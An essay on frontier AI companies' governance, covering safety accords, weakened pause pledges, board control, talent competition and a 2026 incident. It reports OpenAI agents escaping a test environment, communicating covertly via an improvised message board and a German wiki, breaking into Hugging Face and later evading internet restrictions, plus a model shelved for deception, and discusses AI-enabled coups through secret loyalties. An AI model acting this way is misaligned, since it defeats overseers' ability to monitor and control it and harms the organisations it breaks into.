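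Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems it finds;
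3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement.

The committee would receive reports from the people running the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor, and would make sure that the company fixed any problems. The directors could then no longer claim that they hadn't been told. This could be a real improvement, because few of the twelve frameworks promised much outside auditing, and at many companies the chief executive could approve a release without much challenge from the board.

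But the accord doesn't require a company to stop training or hold back a model while fixing a problem, and it doesn't say what happens if the committee and the chief executive disagree. The companies choose their own auditors. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors who would sit on the committee.

Nobody enforces the accord either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks. In June, Trump had already signed an order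 creating an optional review of powerful models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The original accord had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but they may wait longer to learn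 what the auditors found because the audits have no completion deadline.

### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

Older promises have already come up against a company's other interests, and these cases are more revealing than the scores.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later, both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

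OpenAI told US senators that summer that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence. Safety work across the company could include much that any chatbot company has to do anyway, such as blocking abusive requests. OpenAI may have devoted the promised 20% to safety by some definition, but it gave no figures that would let outsiders check.

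The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after July 2023, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total, even before it was spread over four years.

### Google's late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a safety report, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

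The public could already use the model before Google published its safety report, though there is no sign that the delay hurt anyone, and Google may well have done all the tests in time. If a company can put off a safety report by calling a release experimental, it can choose when its promise applies, and people can't use a late report to object before the release.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

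In April 2025 OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The new version allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Under the framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

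Those conditions are better than nothing, and outsiders can at least look for the public announcement. But if several companies have rules like this, one careless developer could allow all the others to lower their standards, and each could truthfully say that it was still more careful than the worst. Stelling and colleagues warn of this and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to that from models its rivals have already released.

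Some of the other edits they found are small but weaken the commitments. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds for AI research as AI substantially accelerating progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The later version compares the acceleration only with "historical rates", which makes it much harder to show that the company has crossed the threshold. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its final framework, published in August 2025, also left out thresholds that had been in the draft. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded those thresholds.

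Neither company gave a clear justification. A company can have good reasons to rewrite a rule, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, and rewriting a public document doesn't necessarily change what the company does internally. But if it doesn't explain the change, outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned something or is backing away from its promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

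Anthropic made a bigger change and explained it at length. In September 2023 it published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it lacked the safeguards that the policy required for its models' capabilities. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a catastrophe.

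The second version, published in October 2024, kept the general commitment but widened the exception so that an ordinary competitor could be reason enough to use it. Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Instead, Anthropic offered regular public reports on the risks of its models, and said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

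Kaplan makes the usual argument against stopping alone, and it is a serious one. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it benefited from the trust that the promise brought. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are racing ahead, because that is when a company will least want to keep it. Outsiders who relied on the pause as a constraint were in fact relying on Anthropic's judgement.

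The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Anthropic's six-week delay that November was voluntary, and no promise required it.

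### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The missing pause mattered again on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The company can meet this threshold either by observing the speed-up or by expecting it. Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

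Announcing this based on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it must have been awkward in a document meant to attract investors. Still, METR judged that same month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI development was accelerating, so the company may have been slow to acknowledge the acceleration. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it crossed a major threshold without the required safeguards, but since version 3 it can continue after announcing that it has met the threshold.

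### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its tests, as a company is meant to do under a safety framework. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

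The decision meant giving up a product launch in a close race, so it is better evidence of good faith than any published policy. But OpenAI made it under unusual scrutiny after the summer's break-ins, and it had another model on the way, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. OpenAI would face a harder test if a model failed when the company had no replacement coming and a rival had just overtaken it.

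## Who leads the companies, and who can remove them?

A safety framework can require tests and reviews, but someone still has to decide whether to release a model that did badly. At OpenAI, that is usually Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. Because these leaders have so much power, it matters what they are like and whether anyone could replace a bad one. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI's board has publicly tried to remove its chief executive.

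### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Altman in June 2023 why people should trust him, he said that they shouldn't. He added that he had no supervoting shares and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important.

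On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to fire Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

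Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they named Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch, interim chief executive in place of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Within hours, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The board still had its legal powers, but if it used them to keep Altman out, it risked losing almost all the staff the company depended on.

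Altman returned four days after his dismissal. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not get his own seat back immediately, and he agreed to an outside review.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also noted that the directors had rushed the decision and given him no chance to respond. OpenAI then restored him to the board. The company has never published a full report, so outsiders can't see what Altman told the directors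 or what he left out.

The dismissal still had something to do with safety. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they can't rely on what he tells them, they can't oversee safety, whatever the immediate dispute is about.

### What the witnesses said in 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, and several of Altman's former colleagues testified about him. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner said there had been "no single cause", only a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, two of his senior managers had also complained to the board about his management. Toner testified that she first heard about the release of ChatGPT when an employee asked another director whether the board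 knew about it.

Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Altman had set his executives against one another. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid in the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always" after a long pause, according to a reporter's account in Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026).

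These accounts are consistent with each other, and they come from people who dealt with Altman in different roles. But Musk runs a competitor, his lawyers were trying to discredit Altman, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded their own AI companies. Murati and Sutskever also signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, though Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Someone can evidently think a leader is dishonest and still want him back if the alternative is the company's collapse, so the letter is poor evidence that Altman's colleagues trusted him.

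Quartz (2026) reports that Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification for it. The review partly supports his complaint about how the directors handled the dismissal. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. The jury did not have to choose between these accounts because it decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

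### Who could remove the other leaders

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and dismiss its chief executive. A chief executive who holds most of the shareholder votes can replace any director who opposes him.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement, although he owns only around 13% of the company. Meta's directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to dismiss them. In 2019, about two-thirds of outside shareholders backed a proposal for an independent chair, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated it.

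Musk's control of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, is at least as secure. Regulatory filings from before the merger show that he held nearly 80% of the votes. The merger may have changed that figure, but he still has a majority.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about 52% of the votes, so neither can control the company without the support of the other or of other shareholders. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, could dismiss Demis Hassabis, the directors could dismiss Pichai, and the founders could replace the directors. Hassabis would therefore be much easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk, but only by people above him at Alphabet.

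Nadella is even easier to remove, because no shareholder has a majority of the votes at Microsoft. This may not make Microsoft any safer. Shareholders who can dismiss a reckless chief executive can also dismiss a cautious one, and those who bought their shares to make money might dismiss the cautious one more quickly. Founders often defend supervoting shares on similar grounds, since the shares let them accept short-term losses that other investors would punish. No shareholder could overrule Zuckerberg if he halted Meta's superintelligence work, or if he decided to skip the safety tests.

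Founder control is also becoming more common. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic adopted such a structure in November 2026, with a single share that gives its founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, though its trust elects most of the directors. Big investors have opposed these structures for years, but technology companies that have them beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

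### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. The ethics board they had asked for when the company was sold reportedly met only once. They wanted a structure similar to a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they announced a plan to separate from Google. Google never agreed, and in April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had ended.

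Google had little reason to agree. It owned DeepMind, paid its bills, and had recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders had far more bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their consent, but the board they negotiated then had no legal authority.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. This gave him more influence within Google but did not make him more independent of it. If he wanted to stop a model and Alphabet's leaders wanted to release it, he could argue with them or resign.

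### Who has the final say over a release

OpenAI is unusually clear about who decides whether to release a model. The chief executive makes the decision, but the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Anthropic's 2024 framework gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, so both decision-makers had much the same stake in the company. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to its board on such questions.

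Meta's framework refers to senior decision-makers, and Google DeepMind's refers to governance bodies without identifying them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reject both approaches. They want each developer to name a person whom others can ask afterwards why the decision was made, because when a committee decides, it tends to be unclear who is responsible. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder could overrule anyone else the company named, so the right people to name may be Zuckerberg and Musk.

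### Meta's choice of Alexandr Wang

A leader's appointments can show what he values. In June 2025, Zuckerberg chose Alexandr Wang, then 28, to run Meta's new superintelligence effort. Wang had founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with labelled training data, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company as part of the deal. He had built a large business quickly and knew a lot about what Meta's rivals were buying. But he had not led the training of a frontier model and was not known for research on controlling one.

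Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers two months earlier. Judging from the timing, Zuckerberg seems to have chosen someone he thought could help the company catch up fast, though he may have had other reasons.

Wang acknowledges the dangers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons and predicted that states would sabotage a rival that came close to building it. But the paper is mostly about governments deterring each other, and gives little idea of what Wang would do if one of Meta's models failed a test.

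Hassabis and Amodei are both researchers, which probably helps them understand a technical warning but doesn't necessarily make them more willing to act on it. Altman came from investing, and the company he runs has shelved a model that fell short in its tests.

### What OpenAI did about the warnings in 2026

How a company behaves in an emergency is better evidence of whether it can be trusted than its leaders' backgrounds are. Before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

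In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board. The people on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. The company later repaired the affected service and let the evaluations resume. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

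The agents got into Hugging Face's systems within a week of the restart. Hugging Face publicly reported an attack on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20 and disclosed its involvement the next day.

One team's warning seems not to have reached the next, and none of this suggests that Altman knew about the danger and chose to accept it. But executives are responsible for how teams share warnings and which safeguards the company uses. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

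OpenAI was fairly open afterwards. It published a detailed technical report, acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. It was slower to admit that its agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept quiet about this for weeks.

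OpenAI's own framework has a "Critical" level for models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought the company might already have reached this level. OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether it had, and halting development would have been very expensive.

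In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Altman told Time that the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and that the decision wasn't about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

The company also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most useful change, because staff let the June evaluation continue when they saw no need to stop it, and the new rule makes pausing the default. The technical fixes were incomplete, since another agent got round OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, but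 that time the company halted training of its most capable models.

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests, and three months later the company delayed pretraining to work on alignment and security.

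### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should eventually give to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. Wang and Altman both opposed a handover, without naming Anthropic. Wang wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and at a New York Times conference he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

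Mills connected the view to statements Amodei had made over several years. In February Amodei told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depend on. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

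Amodei answered the same day. "No, I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will'", he wrote, calling the suggestion absurd. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and thinks the article confused governing society with completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He did not address his earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

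His distinction is reasonable for cars, but many decisions fall between driving and governing. An AI system that decides which patients get a scarce treatment is completing a task, but it is also exercising authority that people normally expect someone to answer for. Running the economy he describes in his 2024 essay sounds much closer to governing than to driving.

Still, Amodei has a point about his rivals. Altman and Wang named no decision that they would keep from AI but Anthropic would hand over, and all three companies build products that take over more and more human work. Castro thinks the leaders may be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give up control "one delegation at a time". If they are right, a company could lose control of its AI even under a chief executive who sincerely opposes any handover. Anthropic said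 that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, so whether its staff can still check that work probably matters more than what any of these men said in November.

Their statements also leave open which people would be in control. A superintelligence that obeyed Mark Zuckerberg would be under human control.

### Can outsiders rely on a leader's character?

As long as the law is weak, a leader's character matters a great deal. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic delayed one, though no law required either to do so. VandeHei (2026) argues in *How to think about the AI gods* that knowing what motivates each leader helps explain his business strategy and his conflicts with the others. The character of the people who check these leaders matters too. Frazier calls the selection of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

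But outsiders are badly placed to judge it. Sutskever worked with Altman for years, spent about a year considering whether to act, and then reversed himself within days of acting. Someone who has only watched a few interviews is unlikely to judge better. Good leaders can also leave or come under pressure they can't resist. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that companies acting in good faith can all end up moving faster than any of them considers wise, and replacing one well-meaning chief executive with another would not change that. Even Amodei, who favours voluntary action by companies, accepts that governments will have to act too, though he warns that regulation often backfires.

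A useful test of a safeguard is whether it would still work if the leader were dishonest. At OpenAI in 2023, the board's legal right to dismiss Sam Altman would still have worked. But the directors had no reliable source of information apart from Altman, whom they were supervising. They also had no public case ready when they dismissed him and no assurance that staff or Microsoft would stay. A future board could arrange all of these in advance. Making the leader removable would be much harder at Meta or SpaceX, where he would have to give up votes he already holds.

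### Could insiders use AI to seize power?

OpenAI's founders worried about one person controlling AGI long before their AI could do much. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever told him in an email, later made public through litigation, that they shouldn't create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had also wanted his control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Altman told the court that the founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents", as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

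*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how someone might use AI to seize power. Taking over a country normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

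The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally. Insiders at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that an army or ministry that bought it would unknowingly rely on a system that served somebody else. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them.

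A similar change could happen inside a company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and overturned the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, because the company could not function without them. They could have used the same threat against a chief executive, but once AI does most of the research, he could let them leave.

There are good reasons to doubt that a company could do this soon. It has no army, and governments can cut off its electricity or arrest its executives. Its closest rivals are only months behind, so they could help a government respond. But a few months might become a decisive lead if AI research speeds up enough, and insiders might work with officials who already command soldiers. Fisher, writing on how to protect democracy from AI-powered tyranny, argues that laws alone would not restrain an executive branch with superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts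 would need their own AI to oversee it.

Anthropic's published rules require its Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. Such refusals could thwart an executive who only gives the model orders, but they offer less protection against one who can have the model retrained. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties and several independent parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

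Zuckerberg has also called for spreading power widely. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and asks whether superintelligence will be restricted to a few institutions or become "a tool that empowers everyone". Wider access could make it harder for one group to dominate the rest. But using Meta's AI gives people no say in how the company trains it or what it does with the most powerful versions, and Zuckerberg has not offered to give up his voting majority.

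## How do companies recruit top researchers, and what does it change?

Few people have the experience to train a frontier model, and companies compete hard for them. Where these researchers choose to work affects how many companies can build superintelligence, how closely matched those companies are, and who inside each one worries about the danger. Meta made the most expensive attempt to hire many of them at once.

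### Meta's recruitment drive

Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI in June 2025 brought in Alexandr Wang and some of his colleagues. Zuckerberg also drew up a list of researchers he wanted and visited some of them at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. On June 30 he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs to staff and named eleven new researchers. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the voice start-up Sesame. Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, also joined after Meta reportedly tried to buy his company.

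Wired reported that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of it in the first year, according to Telecom Live's *Meta offering OpenAI researchers up to $300 million*. Wired also reported that Meta had made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called such claims false. Lucas Beyer, who joined Meta from OpenAI, also denied getting a $100 million signing bonus. Perhaps a few people got offers of that size and most got far less, which is roughly what Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff.

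Altman, who had his own reasons to talk about the offers, said that Meta had offered his staff $100 million packages, and he boasted that nobody important had accepted, but several researchers left within days, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something".

Meta had trouble keeping some of its recruits. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each left after less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025), and Shengjia Zhao reportedly came close to leaving before Meta made him chief scientist. Meta says he had led the new lab's science from the start. Business Insider counted at least eight departures in under two months, but TipRanks notes that most of them were people who had worked at Meta for years. The highly paid newcomers may have unsettled existing staff. In October 2025 Meta cut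 about 600 AI jobs but spared the small group around Wang. A month later Yann LeCun, who had set up Meta's AI research lab in 2013, announced he was leaving to start a company.

Entrepreneur reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that description of the offer. He joined Meta a few months later. He left in September 2026, after waiting for Meta to launch Muse, its new family of open-source models and an AI assistant (Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). By then Meta had hired another Thinking Machines co-founder, Luke Metz, who had returned to OpenAI earlier that year (Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

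After about 18 months, Meta has a new family of models and is still recruiting well-known researchers. Its spending has kept it competitive, but the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't tell how far behind Meta would be if it had kept its old team.

### Why one researcher can be worth $100 million

If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, a researcher who finds a way to get the same results with 1% less saves it $100 million a year. A pay package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year, so it pays for itself if the researcher cuts the computing power needed by 0.75% at the start and the saving lasts.

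This illustration may overstate what the researcher adds. If a colleague would have found the same improvement three months later, hiring the researcher saved only three months of costs, or $25 million. But it also leaves out much of what companies are paying for. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) mentions judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. A big training run can occupy a large part of a company's computers for months, and someone who notices a problem early could save far more than 1%.

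Hiring a rival's researcher also slows the rival down. That can make a researcher worth more to Meta than their work alone, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from the extra pay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) points out that the bidding also makes it harder for governments to hire people who understand frontier models. Governments need such people to check what the companies say.

### Start-ups and deals for whole teams

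Researchers who don't want to work for an existing company can often raise enough money to start their own. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati left and started Thinking Machines.

Investors now fund teams long before they have a product. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first big funding round, in July 2025, but by January 2026 OpenAI had hired back several of the start-up's founders and staff, Fortune (2026) reports. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In August 2026 Google lost its long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other prominent researchers to a new company, Discovery Loop,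 according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The same afternoon, Demis Hassabis said he would hand day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

A large company can also hire a start-up's leaders and researchers, pay for a licence to its technology, and leave the rest of the firm behind. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, for a reported $650 million, and Google did it with Character.AI that August. These deals are quick, partly because competition authorities can take months to review a normal acquisition. Authorities can still review these deals, however. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

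Google paid more than $2 billion in the Character.AI deal, largely to get Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most modern language models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later.

These deals can also leave a company without the people who could keep its safety promises. Inflection made the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight months later most of its staff worked for Microsoft. This probably did little harm because Microsoft had made the same commitments, but a future buyer may not have made any.

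### Non-competes in California and Britain

Researchers can move this freely partly because California, under a law from 1872, does not enforce non-competes, contract terms that stop people working for a rival after they leave. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for employers there to include one in most employment contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so a researcher can leave one and start at another within days.

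English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff, and paid them during that time. AI models go out of date within months, so much of what a researcher knows may no longer be valuable after a year. In 2023 the British government said it would cap non-competes at three months, but it lost office the next year without passing a law to do so.

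Companies in California can still sue under trade secret law. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before moving to OpenAI. But the law is much better at stopping former employees from using copied files than from using what they remember.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley because ideas spread between firms as people moved. In superintelligence development, a non-compete might slow the spread of dangerous know-how and give a careful leader more time. But it also stops a researcher who thinks an employer is reckless from going straight to a more careful one.

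### What researchers take with them

Researchers know things that their published papers usually leave out, such as what failed, which shortcuts to avoid and how to tell that a training run is in trouble. This knowledge becomes more valuable as companies publish less. Nolan describes a six-month embargo, first reported by the Financial Times in April 2025, that DeepMind placed on some sensitive papers to stop competitors benefiting from its research. The tighter rules also frustrated researchers who wanted to publish, and some of them may have taken their knowledge to those competitors.

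Several of Anthropic's founders brought this kind of knowledge from their work on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, so the new company could soon compete with OpenAI.

When a top researcher changes companies, colleagues often follow. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind.

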